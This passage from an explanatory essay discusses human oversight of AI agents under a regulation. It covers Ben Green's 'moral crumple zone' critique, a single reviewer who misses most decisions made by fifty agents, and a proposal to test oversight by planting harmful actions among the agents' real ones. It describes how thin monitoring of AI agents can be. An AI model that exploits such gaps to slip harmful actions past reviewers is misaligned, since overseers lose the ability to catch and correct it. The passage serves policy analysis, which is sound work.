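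If the fifty agents screened job applications instead of ordering stock, the company could appoint a trained reviewer, give her written authority and a stop button, and still leave 97% of the decisions unseen. It would meet several of the Act's requirements, but whether it met all of them would depend on how strictly regulators and courts interpret the word "effectively".

### Do oversight rules only move the blame?

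Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, made the best-known criticism of such rules in 2022, after reviewing 41 policies that called for people to oversee algorithms used by governments. He cited research suggesting that people can't reliably do what the policies expect, because they follow an algorithm's bad advice and override its good advice. He also argued that the policies, though meant to protect the public, make flawed algorithms seem safe enough to use. When one of these algorithms causes harm, the agency that bought it and the company that sold it can blame the person who was supposed to catch the mistake, which makes that person a moral crumple zone.

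Green mostly had in mind officials who consider one recommendation at a time, such as a judge given a risk score. His argument is stronger when one person oversees fifty agents, because she won't see most of their decisions. Mitchell and colleagues, who cite his work, similarly complain that governance frameworks contain little about whether overseers can realistically do what is required of them at each decision.

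There is still a good case for keeping the rules. Without them, a company could run a high-risk system that nobody had the authority to stop. A reviewer who tells her manager that she needs training or more time has a better argument if the law requires her employer to provide support. The Act's fines for breaching these duties, which can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, also apply to the companies that build and use the systems rather than the employee they appoint. Her employer could still dismiss her and the public could still blame her, but regulators have a reason to look at the company first.

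Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm, and to show evidence that the planned oversight works, before the public reviews the decision. This would put the burden of proof on the people who choose the system. It would also take time and money, and a test before launch might not predict how a reviewer performs after six months of routine approvals.

Regulators could combine his approach with the existing rules by requiring companies to test their oversight regularly. A company would plant harmful actions among its agents' real ones, without letting any of them take effect, and report what share its reviewers stopped. If the warehouse company's reviewer stopped 2.4% of them, the company would have to run fewer agents, improve the filter or hire more people before it could call the arrangement effective. The reviewer would also have written proof, before anything went wrong, that most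 harmful actions never reached her.
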